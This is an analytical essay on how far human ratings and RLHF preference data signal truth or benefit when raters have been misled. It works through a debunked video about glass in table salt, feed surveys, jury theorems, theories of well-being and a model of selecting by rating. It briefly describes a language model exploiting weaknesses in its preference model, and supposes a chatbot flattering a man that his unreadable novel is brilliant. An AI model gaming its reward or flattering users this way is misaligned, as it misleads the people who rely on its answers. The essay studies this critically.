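# Human ratings as a signal of truth, benefit and value when raters can be misled

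## A false warning that viewers would rate highly

A rating is a person's explicit judgement of an item, such as the stars someone gives a video, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a reply to a survey question, or a choice between two responses. Companies that run feeds, shops and chatbots collect many ratings, both to measure how well a system works and to decide what it does next. Both uses assume that people can tell, at least on average, whether an item was accurate or did them good. This assumption is least reliable when the item itself has given the person a false belief, because the person then judges the item in light of that belief. Such a person is a misled rater. A false claim about table salt illustrates the problem.

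A video posted on Facebook on 9 April 2024 shows a person in a supermarket aisle reaching for Morton Salt and Walmart's plain salt. A man's voice says the product has killed more people than COVID because it is "50% sea salt, 25% sand and 25% glass". He claims that it causes high blood pressure by cutting up the arteries and veins. Asiedu (2024), in *This claim isn't worth its salt*, checked the story for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet. Morton's iodised salt lists salt, potassium iodide, a sugar that keeps the iodine from evaporating, and an anti-caking compound. Walmart's plain salt lists only salt and a different anti-caking compound. The man offered no evidence of sand or glass, and neither did the natural-wellness website whose text matched a screenshot he used. Eating too much salt does raise blood pressure, but because of the sodium. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on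 Fire", the lowest rating on its scale.

Asiedu gives no count of the video's viewers, and no ratings of it are known, so the high rating here is a thought experiment. A viewer who cares about her family's health believes the man and is then asked in a survey whether the video was worth her time. She sincerely gives it five stars because she thinks she has just learned that there is ground glass in her kitchen cupboard.

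There is some reason to think viewers like her exist. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube concedes that people may report being "very satisfied" by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. False warnings about food can also reach large audiences. New Statesman's *How spurious food safety claims reached an audience of almost 90 million* (2019) describes a video that did so within days, after a producer posted it to her own Facebook profile and wrote that she only wanted "to share awareness". The size of that audience measures engagement, meaning what people do with an item (click, watch, share), but not how many of them believed what they saw or would have rated it highly.

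### Truth, benefit and value

People read ratings as a measure of truth (whether the content is accurate), benefit (whether it leaves the person better off) or value (whether it serves what the person cares about). When a viewer believes the salt video and gives it five stars, her rating is decent evidence of what she cares about, since her concern for her family's health is real. But the video doesn't serve that concern, because its claim is false. Whether it also harms her depends on what she does next.

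If she throws out her table salt, she will avoid little sodium. According to the American Heart Association's *Sodium Sources*, Americans get only about 11% of their sodium from salt they add while cooking or eating, and more than 70% from packaged and restaurant food. She will, however, lose a source of iodine, which the thyroid gland needs to make its hormones. The NIH Office of Dietary Supplements notes that sea salt, kosher salt and Himalayan salt are not usually iodised, and that processed foods almost never contain iodised salt. So if she switches to sea salt, the one ingredient the man in the video didn't object to, she will still get the sodium but not the iodine. Advice that served her concern would be nearly the opposite, to keep the table salt and eat less processed food. As Gahche, of the National Institutes of Health, explained in Healio's *Food is medicine the science behind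 iodine* (2024), people can cut back on processed food, and so on sodium, with little effect on their iodine.

Most people who believed the warning would probably come to no harm beyond wasting a box of salt. The NIH Office of Dietary Supplements describes iodine deficiency as rare in the United States and Canada, and fish, dairy products and eggs also supply iodine. But deficiency can cause birth defects and lower children's IQ, so the risk is greatest for pregnant women and young children who get little iodine from other foods.

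Patel, Longendyke and colleagues (2024) reviewed fifty patient charts at a children's hospital in *Iodine deficiency hypothyroidism in children in recent years* and confirmed iodine deficiency in four children, all with an enlarged thyroid. Three of the four had been eating non-iodised salts. One of these, a five-year-old boy whose family used sea salt, had normal thyroid readings again after he started eating iodised salt. Four cases from one clinic are too few to show how common this is. Two of the three children who ate non-iodised salts also had antibodies that point to autoimmune thyroid disease, and nothing connects any of the families with a video.

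The believer is unlikely to discover her mistake on her own. She cannot inspect her arteries, and economists would call the warning a credence good, meaning that the user cannot judge its quality even after using it. If she did learn the facts, she would presumably withdraw her high rating. A person's informed preference is what they would want or approve of if they knew the relevant facts, and her rating is a poor guide to hers.

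### How ratings become targets

One mistaken five-star rating does almost no damage, but such mistakes do more harm when a company builds a system to raise ratings. Feeds and chatbots raise ratings in different ways.

A feed relies on item-level surveys, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines as users' responses to a question about a specific item, such as whether it was informative or worth their time. Platforms show the question to a small random fraction of users and train a model on the answers. The model predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the prediction becomes part of the score that orders the feed. YouTube asks for one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos that get four or five as what it calls "valued watchtime". It holds back some of the real answers from training to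 test the predictions against them. YouTube's current *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the inputs.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for short videos. Each day Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale of one to five, and a model uses the answers to predict how likely a given user is to be satisfied with a given video. Meta then ranks videos modestly higher if the prediction is high and moves them down if it is low. Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* describes how Facebook has asked users since 2019 whether posts in its main feed were worth their time.

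None of these questions is about accuracy. The believer could truthfully reply that the salt video matched her interests and that, given what she thought it had taught her, it was worth her time. Testing the model on held-back answers doesn't help, because the test measures how well the model predicts what viewers will report. A model that predicts the believer's five stars passes. YouTube recognises this gap and also has trained evaluators judge the quality of news and information videos, with certified experts such as doctors judging those about health. Their judgements can override the surveys.

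Makers of chatbots turn ratings into a target through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. Engineers begin with a language model that they have already trained on good answers written by people. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which of the two they prefer. They then train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

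P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of about 1.4 it is 80%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In the last step, the engineers adjust the language model to get the highest score for its answers, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they began with. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to stop the language model from exploiting weaknesses in the preference model without getting better. The penalty does not separate true answers from convincing ones.

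Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A rater asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. A rater who thought Zuma still held office might well have chosen the first, and that choice would have entered the training data in the same form.

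Training a chatbot on the choices of misled raters could produce falsehoods that nobody had thought of before, because a language model writes its own answers, whereas a feed can only promote videos that somebody has already made.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

Individual ratings can be wrong because people tap the wrong star, get tired, or vary in how generous they are. If these errors are random, meaning that they push a score up as often as down and one person's error is unrelated to another's, they cancel out in a large sample, and quadrupling the number of raters halves the typical error in the average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that this is a fair description of many RLHF tasks, particularly those where one answer is clearly better than the other.

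The salt video causes a different kind of error. Everyone who believes it rates it too high for the same reason, so adding more believers doesn't cancel the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related example in its list of common errors in preference data. Under "confidence bias", it describes raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer.

It is hard to tell how much of the error in real preference data comes from the items themselves, because a count of noisy labels doesn't show why people chose as they did. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.58% in one human-rated dataset and 47.77% in another. It also argues that preference models memorise the erroneous patterns and that later reinforcement learning amplifies them.

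The work of Ghafouri and colleagues is somewhat more relevant. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and when they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This counts against treating rater error as harmless noise, but it is not evidence about misled raters, who may be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues propose identifying genuine preferences partly by whether they stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. The believer in the salt video would pass that test, because she would still give it five stars if asked again next month in different words.

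### How many believers it takes

An example with invented figures shows what item-caused error does to a ranking. Say that viewers who believe the salt video give it 4.8 stars on average, and viewers who doubt it give it 1.5. An accurate video about salt and blood pressure averages 4.0 from believers and doubters alike. If p is the share of believers, the salt video's average is

4.8p + 1.5(1 − p)

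If 80% of viewers believe the false video, its average rating is 4.14, above the accurate video's 4.0. The false video ranks higher whenever the share of believers, p, exceeds 2.5/3.3, or about 76%.

| Believers (invented) | Salt video's average stars | Ahead on average stars | Ahead when each viewer picks one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.82 | accurate video | accurate video |
| 60% | 3.48 | accurate video | salt video |
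| 76% | 4.01 | salt video, barely | salt video |
| 80% | 4.14 | salt video | salt video |

With star ratings, then, doubters can keep the false video out of first place if they make up about a quarter of the audience, because they rate it so low. If they gave it 2.5 stars instead of 1.5, it would rank first with just over 65% of the audience believing it.

Once the share of believers passes the threshold, collecting more ratings makes the wrong ranking more likely, because a larger sample estimates the average rating more accurately and the false warning has the higher average. Suppose 80% of viewers are believers, ratings don't vary within each group, and the accurate video's rating is fixed at 4.0. In a random sample of 100 viewers, the accurate video would still have about a one in eight chance of coming out ahead, because some samples happen to include extra doubters. In a sample of 1,000,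 the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

The last column of the table is closer to RLHF, where people choose between two items. Every believer is assumed to pick the salt video and every doubter the accurate one. How much the doubters dislike the false warning therefore no longer matters, and the share of believers the salt video needs to come out ahead falls from 76% to 50%. With 60% believers, the salt video still gets a lower star rating than the accurate one but wins most of the comparisons, and a preference model fitted to those choices would score it about 0.4 higher.

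In a personalised feed, the false warning may not need to convince a majority, because the model predicts each user's own rating. If it can tell from past behaviour who is likely to believe the warning, it will predict 4.8 stars for those users, and the salt video will rank above the accurate one in their feeds even if they are one viewer in fifty. YouTube reports that its surveys find only a very small portion of viewers satisfied with borderline content, a category that includes conspiracy theories and false cures. That is reassuring about the average viewer, but a feed ranked purely by predicted satisfaction would show that small portion more of it. YouTube's demotion of such videos depends on judgements other than theirs.

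## What a misled person's rating is evidence of

When a company counts a viewer's five-star rating in favour of a video, it relies on her report of something it cannot observe. Philosophers call such evidence testimony. Relying on testimony requires epistemic trust, which means treating someone's report as evidence because one believes that person is competent and sincere.

### Ratings as testimony

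A good witness is competent (she can tell whether a claim is true), sincere (she reports what she believes) and independent of what she is judging (her reasons don't all come from it). A hotel guest who reports that her room was noisy normally meets all three conditions. Suppose she also reports that the tap water is free of lead, because she read it on a card beside the basin. She is just as sincere about the water, but she can't taste lead and her only source is the hotel. Her report therefore provides no more evidence about the lead than the card does.

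The believer in the salt video is in the same position. She cannot inspect her arteries, and all she knows about glass in salt comes from the man whose warning she is rating. She lacks both competence and independence, which can also fail separately. A cardiologist who falls for a forged study is competent but depends on the forger, while a viewer who asks an equally ignorant neighbour has a second source but still lacks competence. The believer's rating is sincere, so checks for bots, paid reviewers and people who click at random will not filter it out.

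How far a rating should change an onlooker's mind depends on how much likelier it is when the content is true than when it is false:

odds of truth after the rating = odds before × P(five stars if true) / P(five stars if false)

Suppose half the health warnings in a feed are true. If viewers give five stars to 60% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones, a five-star rating raises the chance that a warning is true from 50% to 75%. If viewers can't tell the difference and give five stars to 60% of both, the chance stays at 50%, however sincere they are. If false warnings are more alarming and get five stars 80% of the time, while true ones still get them 60% of the time, a five-star rating lowers the chance to about 43%.

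The believer's rating is still good evidence of her concern for her family and of how similar viewers would rate the video. But someone at the platform would be wrong to conclude that a video must be true, or good for viewers, because they will rate it highly.

The believer's rating rests on her trust in the man. If the platform shows the video to more people because of her rating, it is relying on his word, which nobody has checked. People can't avoid this risk by refusing to trust anyone. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues, in work on what he calls hostile epistemology, that the world is far too large for any one person to understand, so people have to take shortcuts and rely on each other.

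### The feeling of having understood

People often don't notice when a video has taught them nothing, and Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* offers an explanation. By "clarity" he means the feeling that goes with understanding something, which can occur without any understanding. He suggests that people use this feeling to decide when to stop thinking. Nobody can think every question through, so people keep investigating what confuses them and move on from what seems clear. The habit is reasonable, but it lets anyone who can produce the feeling get listeners to stop thinking about a claim before they find its flaw.

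Nguyen works out how to fake the feeling of understanding by asking what real understanding is like. Someone who comes to understand a subject enjoys seeing scattered facts fall into place. Afterwards she can explain new cases easily and pass the explanation on. A manipulator can design a story to give people the same sensations, and has an advantage over an honest teacher because the story doesn't have to be accurate, only to hold up until people stop checking. Nguyen's examples include believers in a flat Earth, who told CNN that the world now felt more manageable and that they felt empowered. People who feel this way could well tell YouTube that they are very satisfied.

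The salt warning has some of the same attractions. It explains a common illness with a single cause that is easy to picture, because everyone knows glass cuts. It gives the viewer something to do on her next shopping trip and is short enough to repeat to her sister. The accurate account of where sodium comes from is duller and harder to act on. If a platform asks the viewer whether the video was informative, she has little basis for her answer except the feeling Nguyen describes.

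Nguyen presents the stopping rule as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The best-supported part concerns ease of processing, which psychologists call fluency. People are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen cites a Bayesian analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth where true statements outnumber false ones, and becomes a better guide as that majority grows. This suggests a danger in optimising a feed for videos that make people feel informed. If false videos produce that feeling more effectively, they will fill the feed, and the feeling will become a worse guide to truth.

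Nobody at the company has to intend this. Nguyen points out that an environment can exploit people's mental shortcuts by accident, as an excellent pastry shop undermines a diet. He also rejects the idea that people who are misled this way must be gullible or lazy. If he is right, recruiting more careful raters would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Why repeat custom corrects some ratings

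People revise their shortcuts when they find that these have misled them. But Nguyen notes that only some subjects have obvious tests. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, bridges fall down. A layperson has no comparable way to check a claim about climate science or about what is morally right.

Economists drew a similar distinction between kinds of goods. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying from those that she discovers by using the product. Goods with the first kind of quality, such as the style of a dress, became known as search goods, and goods with the second kind, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna, as experience goods. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer does not discover even by using the product.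 One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased. The patient's experience afterwards is the same whether it was diseased or not.

Customers' choices correct mistakes about search goods and experience goods. Shoppers don't buy a dress they can see is ugly. Bad tuna may sell once because of its label, but the people who bought it don't come back, and their poor ratings warn others. Customers don't react this way to dishonesty about a credence good. If a surgeon removed healthy appendices, his patients would be as grateful as an honest surgeon's and would recommend him to their friends. In terms of the formula above, people who have eaten the tuna are much more likely to rate it highly if it is good than if it is bad, but patients who have had the operation are about equally likely to rate it highly whether or not they needed it.

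A single item can have all three kinds of quality. A viewer can see a video's length and subject before she starts it. By the end she knows whether it held her attention, but she may never know whether it was true. A star rating combines all three, so it can be good evidence that a video is entertaining and almost no evidence that it is accurate. The man in the supermarket may even gain repeat viewers, because a viewer who thinks she has protected her family has a reason to watch his next warning.

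The boundary between experience and credence goods can move. Darby and Karni noted that it blurs when a quality becomes apparent only after a long time, and a test can reveal qualities that ordinary use does not. The family of the five-year-old boy with iodine deficiency could not have tasted that their sea salt lacked iodine, but doctors could measure the effect on his thyroid. A rating given after such a test, known as a hindsight rating, has a better basis. Without a hindsight rating, someone other than the customer has to check the quality.

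### The case for taking people at their word

People can judge for themselves much of what they want from feeds and chatbots, so it is not a credence good. For example, if a viewer reports that a comedy made her laugh, no expert can correct her.

Defenders of ratings start from cases like this. They argue that each person is the best judge of what she enjoys, because she is the one who feels it, and that how she spends her time is up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a related thought behind some theories of welfare, that what is good for a person is naturally linked to what seems good to her. Setting aside someone's verdict for her own good is paternalism, which is especially hard to accept from a company that profits from her attention and could dismiss inconvenient ratings by claiming that the raters didn't know any better.

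Ratings also compare well with behavioral data, the usual alternative. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommender systems still treats what users do, such as clicking, as the truth about whether they are satisfied. Asking users for ratings at least lets them report that they regret a click.

Most of this argument still holds for the salt video. The viewer has authority over her aims, including how much her family's health matters to her compared with the price of salt. Whether there is glass in the box is a question about means, and she has no authority over that. Someone who corrects her about the glass helps her get what she wants.

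Doubting her rating is also different from overriding her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article says that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can think a person is badly mistaken about her own good and still hold, as John Stuart Mill did on some readings, that nobody may interfere with her choices for her own sake. If a platform attaches a fact-check to the salt video instead of removing it, she is still free to watch and believe it.

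Ranking is harder to judge by this standard, because a feed has to put something at the top. A company that simply adds up people's preferences is still deciding for them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this point about methods borrowed from voting theory, in which someone still has to choose what people vote on. For example, a company that asks users whether a post was worth their time has decided not to ask whether they checked it.

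### Whether a pleasant falsehood can be good for someone

Some people would argue that if a false belief makes someone feel better, she is better off and her high rating is correct. This follows from hedonism, the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) gives a simple argument for hedonism: it seems strange that something a person never experiences could affect her well-being.

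Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known challenge to hedonism. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was actually floating in a tank and didn't know it. He thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers have concluded that people want more for themselves than good experiences.

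Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, shows that this conclusion is premature. She knew of no rigorous test of how most people would answer Nozick's question. Even if most would refuse, they might do so because they distrust the machine, prefer whatever situation they are already in, or care about something besides their own welfare. Hawkins would refuse because she would never again know what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know whether or not knowing was good for her. Her example also shows that what benefits a person can differ from what she values. Someone may care about the truth even when it does her no good, and a rating meant to measure what she cares about ought to reflect that.

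Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, from *Normative Ethics* (1998), is closer to ordinary life. He dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. In reality, his wife is unfaithful, his children and neighbours are using him, and his partner has been embezzling from the firm, which is about to go bankrupt. In *Deceived Businessman* (2017), Weijers compares him with a second man who believed the same things and was right, and asks which life one would prefer. If the two men's experiences felt the same, a hedonist must count their lives as equally good for them.

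Derek Parfit gives an example in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that shows where theories divide over such cases. He supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. On what he calls Preference-Hedonism, only features of his life that he can detect by introspection count, so it is enough that he believes nobody is deceiving him. On what he calls the Success Theory, all his preferences about his own life count, so he is worse off if that belief is false.

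Hedonists have replies. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, draws on Fred Feldman's work to suggest that people who pity the businessman are not imagining the case properly. In real life he would probably find out and be miserable, but in the story he never finds out. Petersen adds that many people would hesitate to call the businessman's life bad if he had preferred not to know.

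The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a different reply the strongest. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who value friendship or achievement for its own sake. A hedonist can therefore expect and welcome the attitudes that make people recoil from the machine, without accepting that those attitudes are correct. The article treats the dispute as a stand-off and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism with a quick mention of the machine. Still, Hawkins (2015) notes in *Well-Being* that most philosophers assume something besides mental states matters.

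Hedonism would do little to vindicate the rating of the salt video. The believer was probably frightened rather than pleased, and gave five stars because she thought the warning was useful. A hedonist would also count everything she and her family felt later, including suffering from any illness caused by a lack of iodine. The dispute matters more for falsehoods that are pleasant and never discovered. Suppose a chatbot tells a retired man that his unreadable novel is brilliant. He gives the response five stars and dies happy without showing the novel to anyone else. A hedonist can accept his rating as evidence of benefit, while someone who sides with Nozick would think the deception had deprived him of something.

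Hedonism is also a poor fit for anyone whose main worry is paternalism, because it gives no weight to a person's own considered view of what is good for her. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) observes that even if she cares more about truth than about happiness, hedonists will still insist that happiness is what is good for her.

### Sumner's informed and autonomous rater

Wayne Sumner tried to keep the authority of people's verdicts on their own lives without accepting the businessman's verdict. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), he argued that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. He calls a person "sovereign over her well-being" when she sees her life clearly and endorses it, but her endorsement is open to question if she has misread her circumstances.

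As Petersen explains, the information requirement covers only the parts of a person's life that clearly matter to her, and she knows enough when nothing further would change her evaluation. This suggests testing a rating by asking whether the person would change her score if she knew the facts. The believer in the salt video would take away several stars, whereas someone who enjoyed a costume drama would probably not take away any on learning that the buttons were from the wrong decade.

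Sumner also lets the person judge his own life once he knows the facts. The businessman might decide that his life had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway. Sumner holds that neither answer is the right one and that the choice is the businessman's. Someone worried about paternalism could accept this, since it requires other people to supply only the facts, not the judgement.

The autonomy requirement deals with people who know the facts but whose standards have been lowered. Sumner's examples include a beggar without hope and a wife dominated by her husband, who say they are satisfied because hardship or indoctrination has taught them to expect little. Feeds might raise a milder version of this problem. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes how using a recommender can help form the preferences it is supposed to discover, and Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues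 that such systems can influence who people are. A long-time user's ratings may then lack independence in another way, because the system has helped set the standard she judges it by. But friends and teachers shape people's tastes too, and Sumner never fully worked out which influences undermine autonomy, so it would be a stretch to treat every habit picked up from a feed as indoctrination.

Petersen's sharpest objection to the information requirement is that if happiness based on a false belief cannot count towards welfare, misery based on one shouldn't count against it. Suppose a stranger points a toy gun at someone who thinks it is real, announces that he will shoot at the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. Those ten seconds were surely bad for the victim, as an evening of terror is for a parent who believes the salt video. One response is to count uninformed feelings, but for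 less than informed ones. Petersen replies that being informed would then no longer be a necessary condition of welfare. That would damage Sumner's theory, but the response would still work for a platform, which can give a rating less weight without discarding it.

Petersen also asks what happens when informed verdicts conflict. A person might judge at forty that an earlier period of happy ignorance was worthless, then judge at sixty, knowing the same facts but holding different values, that it was good. Sumner's theory doesn't settle which verdict has authority. Anyone who wants to replace people's first ratings with later, better-informed ones faces the same question.

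### What people would want if they knew more

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton applied the idea of being informed to desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of her, advising her in her actual situation, would want her to want. Such an adviser would know what was in the box and would not want the believer to throw it out.

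The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of such views with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the other lives would be like, so his choice, though sincere, is weak evidence that staying is best for him.

It is unclear which facts the informed person should have, or who should pick them. A viewer may give five stars to an accurate recipe for roast lamb, but might give it one star after watching footage from a slaughterhouse. The footage might have informed her, or it might only have disgusted her. If a company may discount any rating that more information would change, it can discount nearly all of them, and its choice of facts will decide the outcome. A narrower rule would discount a rating only when it depends on a false belief about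 something the person already cares about. That rule would discount the rating of the salt video but not the five stars for the lamb recipe. Someone must still decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for the contents of a box of salt and much harder for a disputed claim about economic policy.

Even complete information may not settle what is good for someone. The encyclopedia gives John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others take the example to show that informed desire is the wrong standard.

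It is also unclear whether a person benefits from getting what she would want only if she were fully informed. Suppose a fully informed version of the viewer would want to watch an hour on the sodium in packaged bread, but the actual viewer does not. The encyclopedia argues that giving someone a thing she would want only if she were better informed does not benefit her by fulfilling a desire, because she has no desire for it. Anyone who claims that it still benefits her has moved to a different theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

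This objection is weaker when someone is mistaken about how to get what she wants. The viewer already wants her family to be healthy, and accurate advice about sodium serves that desire even if she would have skipped the video, so nobody has to attribute a new desire to her. The objection is stronger against a company that claims to know its users would prefer opera to game shows if they understood opera.

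### Whether recommender data are about welfare at all

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the link between preference data and welfare more generally. In the dominant account they describe, recommender systems estimate people's preferences and use the estimates to find items that are good for them. This account justifies the systems by their effect on welfare, and it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that researchers on recommender systems have no coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most of the research appeals vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They doubt that the systems work with genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

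According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while preferences could be inferred from choices. A platform that asks people what they thought of a video doesn't have to guess their preferences from clicks. But it still has to infer what is good for them from what they prefer, and that inference fails when a rater has been misled, even if the platform has measured her preference perfectly.

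Khosrowi and Beck sketch a research programme to put recommender systems on a sounder footing. Their criticism weakens the justification researchers give more than it weakens the data, because a measure can carry information before anyone has a good theory of it. People got useful readings from thermometers long before physicists agreed on what heat was. But they could check a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water. Checking a rating in the same way requires evidence of truth or benefit that doesn't come from the raters.

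## Mathematical models of averaging and optimising ratings

Mathematical models can't supply that evidence, but they can show how a crowd's accuracy depends on what its members have in common, and when choosing the highest-rated items leaves people worse off.

### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches 100%.

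For 101 raters who are each right with probability p, the chance is

P(majority right) = Σ (101 choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed over k from 51 to 101

Suppose about 100 raters independently judge whether a health warning is true. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A company that collects more ratings therefore needs to know whether its raters are right more than half the time, which it can't learn from the number of ratings.

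Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but they don't guarantee independence. According to the encyclopedia, votes will still be correlated if the voters have seen the same evidence. People who rate the salt video alone on their phones will give correlated ratings because they have all listened to the same man.

### What shared errors do to the result

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the jury less likely to misread the evidence, but the hair is still misleading however many jurors there are.

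Let m be the chance that the evidence points to the truth, and h the chance that a juror reads it as an ideal observer would. If C is the chance that a majority reads it that way, then

P(majority right) = mC + (1 − m)(1 − C)

As the jury grows, C approaches 100% and the majority's accuracy approaches m. Suppose m is 70% and h is 60%. Each rater is then right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54). The table compares these raters with independent raters of the same accuracy.

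| Raters | Majority right, independent raters | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 101 | 79% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 70% |

Testing raters one at a time would not distinguish the two groups. Dietrich and List prove that when everyone has seen the same evidence, even a unanimous verdict may never put a defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In this example, if half of all warnings are true, the agreement of a million raters raises the chance that a particular warning is true to only 70%.

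The salt video breaks Dietrich and List's assumption that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly. A careful viewer would notice that the man offers no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem, in which people's chance of being right varies with the circumstances and is above 50% more often than it is below. A very large crowd is then right about as often as that chance is above 50%. Such a crowd could be reliable about health warnings in general and still be almost certain to believe a particularly persuasive false one.

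A minority of followers can be enough to make most of a large audience wrong. Suppose viewers who think for themselves are right 60% of the time, while a fraction f believe the man in the video, who is wrong. The share of viewers who are right is then 0.6(1 − f), which falls below half once f exceeds one in six.

Correlation between raters can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that a majority can become more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed, if different groups tend to make opposite errors. A panel that mixes people who distrust food companies with people who trust them might therefore do better than either group alone. But the paper notes that crowds with the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ greatly in accuracy. A company therefore can't work out how reliable its raters are just by measuring how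 often two of them agree.

### Choosing the items with the highest ratings

Condorcet's theorem concerns a single question, whereas a feed picks a few items out of millions. A simple model shows what this does. Let an item's rating be

R = Q + M

where Q is its real quality and M is its misleading appeal, meaning the part of the rating that it earns by giving people false beliefs. Both are measured from their averages, so a typical item scores zero on each. Assume that they are independent and follow normal distributions. If misleading appeal also does harm, the item's true value to the viewer is

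V = Q − cM

where c is the harm that comes with each point of misleading appeal.

A high rating could come from either source, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance, which measures how much it differs between items:

E[Q | R = r] = r var Q / (var Q + var M)

E[M | R = r] = r var M / (var Q + var M)

Subtracting c times the second line from the first gives the expected true value of an item with rating r:

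E[V | R = r] = r (var Q − c var M) / (var Q + var M)

Suppose var Q = 1, var M = 4 and c = 1. An item rated r then has an expected quality of 0.2r, so highly rated items are better made than average. But their expected misleading appeal is 0.8r, which makes their expected true value −0.6r, so a feed does more harm the more strictly it selects by rating.

Selecting by rating helps when var Q is greater than c var M. This condition is likely to hold for comedy, but less likely to hold for credence goods such as health warnings. If var Q = 1 and var M = 4, selecting by rating helps only when c is below 0.25.

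If c is zero, misleading appeal is harmless noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for this case, in which true value always rises with the rating, but by less. The paper's training experiments did not follow that pattern, so harmless, normally distributed noise alone cannot explain their results.

The quantity var Q − c var M is also the covariance between ratings and true value. A company could therefore test whether its ratings help by independently measuring the true value of a random sample of items and checking whether higher-rated items did people more good. If Q and M are normal, the relationship between ratings and true value has the same sign among the very highest-rated items as in the sample.

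Without normality, a random sample can hide what happens at the top of the ranking. Suppose one video in 1,000 gains 10 points from misleading appeal and the rest gain none, with var Q = 1 and c = 1. The correlation between rating and true value across all videos is about 0.82, which looks reassuring. A random sample of 300 videos would probably contain none of the misleading ones, even though they fill the top of the ranking, as the last column of the table shows.

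| Items the feed shows | Average true value, var M = 4 | Average true value, var M = 0.25 | Average true value, one item in 1,000 very misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Top 10% by rating | −2.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Top 1% | −3.6 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Top 0.1% | −4.5 | +2.3 | −10 |

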